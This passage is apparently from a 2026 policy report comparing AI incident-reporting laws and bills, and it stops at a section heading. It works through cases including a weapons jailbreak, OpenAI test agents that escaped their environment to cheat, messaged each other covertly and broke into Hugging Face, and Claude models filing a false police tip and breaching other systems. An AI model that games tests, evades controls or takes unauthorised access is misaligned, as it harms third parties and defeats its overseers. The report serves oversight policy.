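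The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's first formal meeting discussed no new laws or rules. No statute backs the demand, and it carries no set penalty, though few developers would want to defy a government that also buys their products. The task force asked a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to build a reporting system that would give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

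The day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents in the training and testing of advanced AI agents. According to Hoefer, the document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

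A cyberattack, by contrast, targets a computer system or its data. The visa applications were a control incident, because the model crossed a boundary but nobody hacked anything. An event can be both, such as when an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's servers.

The agencies exclude cases in which an attacker's instructions are the main cause, so a user's jailbreak doesn't count as a control incident. This exclusion may be harder to apply when AI agents work in groups. If one agent crosses a boundary because another told it to, investigators have to decide whether the agent that gave the instruction was an attacker or part of the same failure.

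The practices also define a near miss as an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Developers can report both to the three agencies.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, would have a much wider trigger than any of the laws in force. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the US House in June. It would give developers seven days to report to the secretary of commerce from when they know or reasonably believe that something reportable has occurred. The secretary would have to set a shorter deadline for an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

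The bill lists these reportable matters:

- behaviour in which a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access
- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out
- capabilities that could materially help someone attack important software or infrastructure
- evidence that a model can, without prompting, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or safety
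- capabilities that could materially help someone obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- near misses, in which one of the above was reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk, but something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it

The secretary could add further categories by regulation.

The near-miss clause covers incidents avoided only by luck. It can apply if an agent tries to steal a password and fails only because the password has expired. It does not apply if the developer's monitoring system stops the theft, because the safeguard has worked, although the attempt may be reportable as behaviour.

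The bill excludes behaviour that developers see in tests only if it came solely from an evaluation designed to produce it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in use. The developer makes that last judgement, at least at first, and has a reason to dismiss disturbing test results.

Fines could reach $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A developer that reported 30 days late could owe up to $60 million. The bill would let the secretary share reports with intelligence agencies and would limit how those reports could be used against the company that sent them.

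### The other bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, stays closer to California's law. Its July 2026 text lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement for death or injury from two of them. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any "loss of control", a term the bill does not define.

A developer would have to report an incident to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell the police within 24 hours of discovery. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, again with each day counting separately, so a report 30 days late could cost half as much as under the AI Incident Reporting Act. Members of the public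 could also report critical safety incidents, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports.

As California does, the bill would require large developers to send summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. It has no separate reporting trigger for dangerous capabilities.

The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), or H.R. 9333, would not require anyone to report AI flaws. A substitute text from June 2026 would have NIST run a voluntary programme and set up a national database of AI flaws, or adapt an existing one. Its definition of a flaw is the broadest of those discussed here and does not require malice or harm. NIST would first have to convene companies, researchers and others to agree on terminology and on criteria for what belongs in the database.

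*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer bills that go beyond reporting: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would have the Commerce Department oversee evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn of a dangerous capability without waiting for a report, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to report the same incident to the federal government, several states and the EU.

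The table compares the duties and the voluntary schemes. It gives the FRONTIER Act's July text.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority if urgent | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities | In New York, $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
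| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| White House demand, October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal government | None set |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | The three agencies | None |
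| AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed | Models acting against their controls, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, near misses | 7 days, or sooner for imminent or ongoing risk | Secretary of commerce | $2 million per violation, each day counted separately |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Critical safety incident, with injury required less often than in California | 72 hours; 24 hours to the police for imminent danger to life | Under secretary of commerce for AI security | $1 million per violation, each day counted separately |
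| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, proposed | Any AI flaw | Voluntary | NIST or a body it chooses | None |

### Whether the software mandates already cover AI

AI products are also software, so China's vulnerability rules and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may already apply to parts of them. Both clearly matter for ordinary vulnerabilities, such as a flaw in an AI company's phone app that lets an attacker read other users' chats.

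The Cyber Resilience Act expressly covers some AI products, in a provision on products that are also high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't apply to chatbots that exist only as websites, but a company that publishes open weights commercially may well count as a manufacturer, because its customers receive software to run themselves.

It is less clear whether the rules cover jailbreaks. The EU act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and a broad reading of "susceptibility" could include a model's tendency to drop a refusal under persuasion. If regulators accepted that reading, a developer might have to report a jailbreak within 24 hours of learning that criminals were using it against its app. China's rules are written for technical weaknesses in specific versions of a product, so they fit a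 memory error better than persuasive text. Either regulator could settle the question with brief guidance.

Neither law covers dangerous capabilities, because a model that finds vulnerabilities on request is working as its developer intended. China and the EU also have separate rules on AI incidents. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), they were the only two jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California has since passed SB 53.

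### A jailbreak that has harmed nobody

Suppose an independent researcher finds text that gets five companies' models to help someone grow a dangerous virus. The researcher tells one of the companies. Nobody else knows of the text, and nobody has used it to do harm.

California, New York and Illinois would not require the developer to report the jailbreak, because nobody has stolen the model's weights or suffered harm, the developer has not lost control of the model, and the user, not the model, is being deceptive. The FRONTIER Act would remove the injury requirement, but it would not require a report either, because there has been no incident. The EU AI Act would not require one because it also requires harm. The Cyber Resilience Act would not require one even if a regulator treated the jailbreak as a vulnerability, because no malicious actor has used it.

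China's two-day reporting duty would apply only if the ministry treats jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. A covered developer would then have to report this jailbreak within two days of confirming the researcher's account, whether or not anyone had misused it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act is the only American bill that would probably require a report. The researcher has shown that the model can help with a biological weapon, and that capability is itself reportable if the help goes beyond what an unskilled person could otherwise get. The near-miss clause may also apply, because it gives a user's lack of intent as an example of luck that can prevent harm, and the researcher meant no harm. The developer could still argue that harm was not "reasonably likely" while only one person knew the text.

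That report might not protect the other four companies' models from the same attack. Developers have to report only what they know about, so the other four have nothing to report until someone tells them. The bill lets the secretary use reports to prevent a risk to public safety, which would presumably allow the secretary to warn the other companies, but it does not require a warning.

The voluntary schemes differ on whether they cover this case. The flaw database proposed in H.R. 9333 would suit it well, because the bill's definition requires neither harm nor malice and researchers could report directly. The NIST, NSA and CISA practices exclude it because a user directed the model. The reporting system the White House has asked for would include jailbreaks, but the task force has not yet decided which ones.

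### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were largely trying to cheat by finding the answers elsewhere.

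Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool.

OpenAI's account gives these dates:

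| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after heavy agent activity causes an outage; the leaders handling it do not grasp what the agents have been doing |
| 10–12 July | Agents find and use Hugging Face credentials, then break into its servers |
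| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report this incident, although it was one of the most serious failures of control that any developer had disclosed. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's agents did get around its controls, but the deception clause also requires that they used deceptive techniques against OpenAI and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A regulator could argue that secret messages between agents amount to deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents were cheating on a test and that misleading their developer was not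 their particular aim. The same dispute would arise under the New York and Illinois laws.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report this incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it did, but that future incidents may not be covered. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the duty applied even here, because the attack killed or injured nobody, did not disrupt critical infrastructure and arguably did no serious harm to property. The main model may also fall outside the act, which regulates models that companies place on the EU market, because OpenAI never meant to release it. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Calif used to find the PHP flaw a few weeks later, also took part and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

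OpenAI informed the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the office is also investigating Anthropic, whose models broke into other companies' systems during security tests. Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg, writes in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the first formal cases under the act's rules for general-purpose models could open this month or in January. These cases may determine how far the act applies to a developer's internal testing.

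Both federal bills would probably have covered the incident. It looks like a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, which would have given OpenAI until 22 July to report it, counting from the first alert. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, OpenAI would have had to report the agents' unauthorised access by 26 July. The exclusion for test behaviour should not have applied, because OpenAI had designed ExploitGym to get models to attack the software inside the test, not to leave the test.

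OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came before either deadline. Only the AI Incident Reporting Act might have given the government a warning before the break-in, because it could have required a report about the agents' behaviour in May. By then the agents had already got around safeguards and reached the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed. With a seven-day deadline, the report would have been due in early June, about five weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI might have argued that it did not "know" what one team had seen, and an official might have ignored a report about an odd message board.

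Under the federal practices, the event would count as both a control incident and a cyberattack, with OpenAI's models as the source and Hugging Face as the target. If the practices had existed in May, the first unauthorised internet access might have counted as a control incident, or at least a near miss, but OpenAI would have been free to keep it private.

The software mandates would cover a different part of the incident, the agents' exploitation of a vulnerability in Artifactory before they reached Hugging Face. Artifactory is a JFrog product that OpenAI ran to supply its agents with software packages. OpenAI had told JFrog about the vulnerability by 8 July. If JFrog was subject to China's rules, it then had two days to report the vulnerability there. The EU's reporting duty did not begin until September. If the same events happened today, JFrog would have 24 hours to report after learning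 of the attack, provided that an AI agent cheating on a test counts as a "malicious actor", a term lawmakers clearly wrote with people in mind. JFrog would have to report the vulnerability in its product, but would not have to explain that OpenAI had lost control of its models.

The table shows how the rules apply to the two cases, counting laws and duties that began after July as if they were already in force.

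| Rule | Jailbreak that has harmed nobody | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Probably not, unless the deception clause applies |
| EU AI Act | No | Disputed |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, if it gives serious help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure | Yes, and possibly from late May |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Probably, as a loss of control |
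| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| White House demand | Probably, if the planned system includes it | Yes |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No | Yes, voluntarily |
| China's vulnerability rules | Only if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability | The vulnerabilities the agents used, if their makers are covered |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Possibly the vulnerability in JFrog's product |

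### What narrow and broad triggers get wrong

When a law requires reports only of incidents that cause harm, the duty to report depends partly on luck. OpenAI's agents took over a Hugging Face server while looking for test answers. With the same weak controls, they could have reached a hospital's systems and injured patients, and California's law would clearly have required a report only in that case. An agency that receives reports only of harmful incidents will learn about failures of control after they have hurt someone.

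Voluntary disclosure has not reliably made up for this. One of OpenAI's agents also broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only did so after a newspaper asked. A broad American or European reporting duty would not have guaranteed Australia a warning, because none of these rules requires a developer to notify the government of the country where its model did damage.

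An advantage of narrow triggers like California's is that any event that meets the definition is almost certainly important, so officials can treat every report as urgent and developers have little excuse for missing one. The European software mandate similarly filters out thousands of minor vulnerabilities by requiring reports only of vulnerabilities that are being actively exploited.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, by contrast, could require too many reports, because its clause on model behaviour contains no test of severity. A coding agent that works around a blocked command to finish a task has arguably "circumvented safeguards", and agents do this fairly often. If it happened once in 100,000 tasks, and a developer's customers ran 10 million tasks a day, the developer would have 100 events to report every day. The secretary could reduce the number through guidelines, which the bill says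 should avoid duplication and undue burden, but Congress would be leaving the department to decide how serious an event must be to report, one of the most important choices in the bill.

The capability clauses would also make developers report a lot of information the government already has. Under the bill, the secretary would decide which models to cover largely by whether they have the capabilities that developers must report, so the developer of a covered model would often have something to report from the first day. After GPT-5.6 Sol helped Calif find the PHP flaw, any similar model could arguably "materially enable" attacks on widely used software. The bill doesn't make clear whether a developer should report such a capability once per model or each time someone finds a new use for it. For capabilities that develop gradually, California's quarterly summaries may work better than a seven-day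 deadline, with an early report only when a model does something that its last assessment did not foresee.

In software law, the Cyber Resilience Act takes a middle course by also covering an incident that "is capable of" harming a product's security. If the AI Act used a similar phrase instead of requiring actual harm, it would have clearly covered the Hugging Face break-in. The federal definition of a control incident has a comparable effect because it does not require harm to outsiders but does require the agent's actions to be significant. It would cover the visa applications and exclude most blocked commands.

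Neither approach deals with the jailbreak. If developers had to report it only after criminals had used it, as the EU requires for software vulnerabilities, the text would stay out of government files, but the other four developers would get no warning. If it had to be reported on discovery, as China requires, those four could be warned earlier, but the government would be collecting working attacks that some of them may not be able to block.

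## How fast a report should reach the government

A deadline of 24 hours or 15 days limits how long a developer may wait once it knows about a failure. How soon anyone is safer also depends on how long the developer takes to notice the failure, and on what happens after the report arrives. Four clocks run one after another:

- event to detection: how long the failure goes unnoticed
- detection to report: how long the developer takes to tell the authorities
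- report to action: how long the agency takes to do something useful, such as warning a target
- action to fix: how long it then takes until the danger is gone, including the time users need to install a repair

A reporting deadline directly shortens only the second.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

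Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected the submission in late September, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives 7 October as the day the company told the police. The police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip. The time from submission to report was 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for at least the first 65.

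| Clock | In Philadelphia | Effect of a reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 18 July to late September, nine to eleven weeks | None, if the deadline runs from detection |
| Detection to report | Late September to 7 October, one to two weeks | Shortens it |
| Report to action | Police found the tip in the site's records within three days | None |
| Action to fix | The tip itself needed no correction; Anthropic was still changing its training in October | None |

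The AI laws in force probably did not require Anthropic to report the tip. If a 72-hour deadline had applied, the police would have heard about it between four and 13 days sooner, but still more than two months after the model sent the form. A report to a federal agency would have helped the police only if that agency had passed it on. Anthropic writes in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and itself notified each agency involved.

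Detection can take much longer than it did in Philadelphia. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each session. The scan missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

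A deadline that runs from discovery gives a developer no reason to search like that. It may even discourage searching, since each discovery starts a deadline the developer could miss. Lawmakers who want flaws discovered sooner would have to require developers to keep records and search them regularly. The federal government's voluntary practices partly address this by calling for logs that an agent cannot tamper with.

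When the reporting period starts also depends on whose knowledge the law counts as the company's. If any team's knowledge counts, one team's observation can start the period, as it might have for OpenAI in May. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, a company can delay a report by being slow to tell them.

### What an agency can do with an early report

Supporters of fast reporting say that a government can protect people whom the maker cannot reach. Juhan Lepassaar, the head of ENISA, made a general version of this argument when the EU's reporting platform opened, saying that sharing such reports makes the EU's digital market more resilient (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

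An attacker with a working method usually tries it on more than one target, and the software's maker may hear from only one victim. An agency can warn the other targets, who can then search their logs for the same intruder. It can also advise them to block certain requests or disconnect a product while the maker works on a fix, much as CERT-EU did for PHP.

An agency can also find links between reports that the companies sending them might miss. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. If another developer had been using the same partner's tests, an agency with an early report from Anthropic could have warned that developer to check its connections before its models did any damage.

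Fast reporting helps most while an event is still going on. If an AI agent is inside a hospital's network, a day's delay could be disastrous. If a tip to the police is already in a spam folder, a week's delay would harm only the department's confidence in the company.

Fast reports are also more likely to be wrong, as the retracted claims of attacks on PHP show. The EU's brief first warning can be corrected later, but an agency still has to decide whether to alarm the public based on it.

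### The 2023 letter against early reports

In an open letter dated 3 October 2023, cybersecurity experts asked EU lawmakers to reconsider the reporting duty in the draft Cyber Resilience Act (R Street, *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements*, 2023). EFF, a digital-rights group that joined the letter, counted 56 experts, from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro.

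The draft would have required software publishers to report an unfixed vulnerability to government agencies within 24 hours of its exploitation. The signatories predicted that dozens of agencies would then share a real-time database of unfixed vulnerabilities, which the agencies could not use to protect anyone and attackers would badly want to steal. They pointed out that thieves had already taken vulnerabilities from some of the world's best-protected government bodies. They also feared that governments would use the reports for spying, and that finders would stop telling manufacturers about flaws if every disclosure triggered a round of official notifications.

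Others had raised similar objections. In June 2023 a coalition of industry associations argued in DIGITALEUROPE's *Oversharing is not caring, it is a cyber risk* (2023) that requiring reports of unpatched vulnerabilities would harm security. A separate group of organisations wrote an *Open letter calling on EU lawmakers to not require sharing technical details* with ENISA. Because the critics' demands overlapped, nobody can say how much of the final text is due to the October letter.

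The experts first asked lawmakers to delete the duty. If lawmakers would not do so, the experts wanted four changes:

| Request | Final law |
|---|---|
| Ban agencies from using or sharing the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack | No explicit ban |
| Require reports only when a remedy exists, within 72 hours of its becoming public | Rejected: the first warning is still due within 24 hours. But the full description is due only 14 days after a remedy is available |
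| Exempt vulnerabilities exploited only in good-faith research | Accepted in substance: the duty requires exploitation by a malicious actor |
| Base all reporting on ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard for vulnerability disclosure | Not in the reporting article, though a national team may delay sharing a report to protect a coordinated disclosure |

The experts' second request would have removed most of the danger they described, but it could also have seriously delayed warnings about attacks already under way. Suppose criminals had begun using the PHP flaw in September 2026 and the maintainers had found out. Under the experts' rule, the maintainers would not have had to report it until three days after the fix came out on 21 October. For several weeks, the authorities might not have known about the break-ins, and so might not have told people to disconnect the affected servers. The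 letter is more persuasive against a rule like China's, because when nobody has exploited a vulnerability, an early report creates a new risk of theft and there is no current victim to warn.

### How recipients and waiting time add up

A simple calculation shows what the experts were worried about. Suppose that N agencies hold the details of an unfixed flaw for T days, and that each has the same small probability p of leaking them on any given day. If the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is:

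1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

The term (1 − p) is the chance that one agency has no leak on a given day. The formula raises it to the power NT to get the chance that none of the N agencies has a leak in T days, then subtracts the result from one to get the chance of at least one leak.

The table uses p = 0.0001, which means a given agency has about a 3.6% chance of leaking each year. This value is illustrative, since nobody has measured the true one.

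| Recipients | Days without a fix | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.3% |
| 27 | 30 | 8% |
| 27 | 71, the time from Calif's report to the PHP fix | 17% |
| 3 | 365 | 10% |

The second row represents a report sent to every national team in the EU. The last could represent a jailbreak with no known remedy that a developer reports to NIST, the NSA and CISA. The risk of a leak is slightly higher when three agencies hold that report for a year than when 27 teams hold a software flaw for a month. Reports under an AI law could go to far fewer recipients than under the European one and still be just as likely to leak, because some AI flaws stay open for so long.

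The length of the reporting deadline hardly affects the chance of a leak. If a fix takes 30 days and 27 agencies receive the report, extending the deadline from 24 to 72 hours lowers that chance from about 7.5% to 7%. Sending the report to three agencies instead of 27 lowers it to under 1%, so lawmakers who are worried about leaks would gain much more by cutting the number of recipients.

Real agencies differ from the ones in the formula. Some are more careful than others, and the European teams share a platform, so one break-in there could expose reports meant for all of them. A thief would also probably take everything an agency had, not just one report.

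### What a short first notice gives away

The damage from a leak depends on how much detail the report contains. If a stolen report contains the exact request that breaks into a PHP server, the thief can use it the same day. A thief who learns only that attackers are exploiting a memory error in PHP still has to find the error, which might take weeks, and the fix may be out by then.

Suppose that a short notice is as likely to leak as a full report, but that thieves can build an attack from the notice only one time in ten and from the full report every time. With 27 recipients and 30 days, using short notices lowers the chance of a leak that leads to a new attack from 8% to 0.8%. The agency still learns from a short notice which product is under attack, which is enough to tell people to disconnect it or watch it closely.

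The 2023 signatories doubted that leaving out details would help much. They argued that a skilled person who knows that a vulnerability exists can work out the rest. That objection is stronger now that someone with a hint about where to look can have an AI model examine the code overnight. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that ENISA, in its November 2026 assessment, expects the most advanced AI to reduce the time needed to find a vulnerability from days to hours.

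For jailbreaks, a short notice probably reveals less. Attackers already assume that most models have some jailbreak, so learning that one exists does not narrow their search much. A developer could name the model and the kind of harm, report whether anyone has misused the jailbreak, and send the input later, only to the few recipients who need it to build a defence.

### How much a few days buy when patching takes months

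Early reports do little good if the people at risk respond slowly. ENISA surveyed companies that manage IT systems for other organisations and found that 45% took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems. Attackers can build an exploit for a newly published flaw within days, sometimes within hours or minutes.

If a provider takes 90 days to install a patch, hearing about the flaw two days sooner shortens its exposure by about 2%, and only if it also starts work two days sooner. Early notice is much more useful to a provider that can act faster than it can patch, for example by blocking suspicious traffic or taking a service offline. Many may not be ready to do even that. In the same survey, 43% of these providers had gone a year without a cybersecurity assessment, and a company that has not examined its systems may not know which ones a warning concerns.

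This suggests that ever shorter deadlines would achieve little, though the evidence comes from one part of the industry. A government would probably achieve more with the slow 45% by pressing them to install existing patches than by making manufacturers report within 24 hours instead of 72.

For AI models that run on the developer's own servers, most of the delay in fixing a flaw is the time the developer spends finding a defence that works. A dangerous capability can instead cause delay after a defence is found, because the people who have to respond may be the owners of millions of computers that have nothing to do with AI. The United States faced such a case in the second half of 2026.

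### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers.

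None of the AI laws in force clearly required this report, because nobody had attacked anything. The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably have required it within seven days, since a model that can find such weaknesses could help someone attack important infrastructure. Outsiders cannot check whether the companies reported that quickly, because the companies are keeping the discovery dates and their methods secret.

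The government had the information for months before it warned the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports, without naming sources, that private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within NIST, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

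Officials used part of that time to try to stop the danger from growing by asking the companies to pause the research, partly because they feared China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a 6 December Reuters report that the NSA has already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography. According to Reuters, the agency has also proposed that any future work require security clearances and give it a "first look" at the findings.

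The government also told some people outside the companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Someone briefed Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirming the briefing and advising people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods used on the web, are affected.

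The public warning came on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected. The NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. These operators already faced a deadline of 1 January under the agency's existing rules (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice the same day.

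Replacing old encryption will take far longer than the months of private notice. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own replacement forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain has kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, although its officials now stress that the date is not optional. When a fix takes this long, an early report is valuable because it gives organisations more time to carry it out.

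Keeping the report secret reduced that benefit. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later. If one of these weaknesses leads to a practical attack, messages recorded between the summer and December may become readable, and no one warned their owners to protect them better. But an earlier announcement would have given rivals more time to search for the same weaknesses before anyone had switched to different encryption.

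The NSA's short warning named no affected algorithm, but it may still have revealed the target to experts within a day. It did not reveal the method an attacker would need. Within hours, Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, had compared the warning with the agency's earlier advice in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common form of web encryption, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list of algorithms and was less sure, because the NSA had already recommended the alternatives in 2025. A source then told Bruce Schneier that one of those curves, P-256, was broken, at least in the sense cryptographers give the word.

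Leaving out the details also made the warning harder to follow. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on the mathematics behind the new standards, and many readers confused it with the warning. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was while the price of Bitcoin plunged. The joint statement of 5 December was partly meant to calm people.

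Hurst argues that organisations did not need to know which algorithms were affected, because the remedy was the same either way. Hurst is right about the remedy, but an organisation with thousands of systems also has to decide which to move first. Soghoian fears that without better information many will rush, spending more and risking outages of important services. NIST, which sets the standards for civilian cryptography, could have helped them choose. One of its offices had known about the problem for months before NIST posted its statement late on 3 December. In it, NIST told organisations to start with their high-risk and critical systems but named no algorithms, and it promised a faster timetable for retiring the old standards without giving dates.

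## Whether reported flaws are put to state use

The NSA, which learned of the encryption weaknesses months before the public did, protects American government systems and also spies on foreign ones. An agency with both jobs can use a report to help fix a flaw or to exploit it while others are still unprotected. Diversion means using reported flaws for a state's own spying, hacking or military aims instead of fixing them. The experts who signed the 2023 open letter feared diversion in Europe, but most of the evidence comes from China, whose industry ministry has received reports of unfixed vulnerabilities since 2021.

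### From the industry ministry to an intelligence office

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces where a report can go after a company sends it to MIIT. The study, written for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, relies on regulations, official websites, a database charter and membership lists.

| Step | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A company reports a vulnerability to MIIT's platform | The 2021 rules, and lists of companies that submit reports, including some foreign ones | How many companies comply |
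| MIIT passes it to CNCERT and to the police ministry's notification centre | The 2021 rules | What the police do with it |
| CNCERT's own database distributes vulnerability data to partner organisations | The database's charter | Which reports each partner can read |
| One partner is an office of the Ministry of State Security | The list of partners, and earlier research linking the office to the ministry | Whether the office passes details to hackers |
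| State hackers use the vulnerability | Inference from the other steps | Whether and how often this happens |

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence agency. One partner is the Beijing office of its 13th Bureau, which operates as an information security evaluation centre. Other partners include Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that Cary and Del Rosso connect to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem, and a university centre in Shanghai that researches attack and defence. Officially, the partners are supposed to use the data in the security services they provide to customers.

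Outsiders cannot trace a report all the way along this route. MIIT admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number to its platform. The platform's help pages show that some users can read some reports, but don't make clear which users. Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with ties to offensive hacking would be negligent if they didn't use what they can read. That is a sensible guess about how intelligence agencies behave, but the study includes no observed case. The Record nevertheless reports the sharing with state hackers as fact, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote in 2022 that the MSS exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government.

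A fall in publications provides some indirect evidence. CNCERT's database has a branch for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. It published a few hundred vulnerabilities a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso reason that if MIIT had told the makers about the flaws reported to it, the makers would have released fixes and CNCERT would then have published the entries. At least one foreign company that reported its own flaws said it received no reports in return about flaws others had found in its products.

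A ministry might behave this way because it was saving flaws for its spies, or because it had no working procedure for notifying foreign companies. Cary and Del Rosso themselves suspect that the agencies running China's databases are competing over jurisdiction.

### Where else Chinese agencies get vulnerabilities

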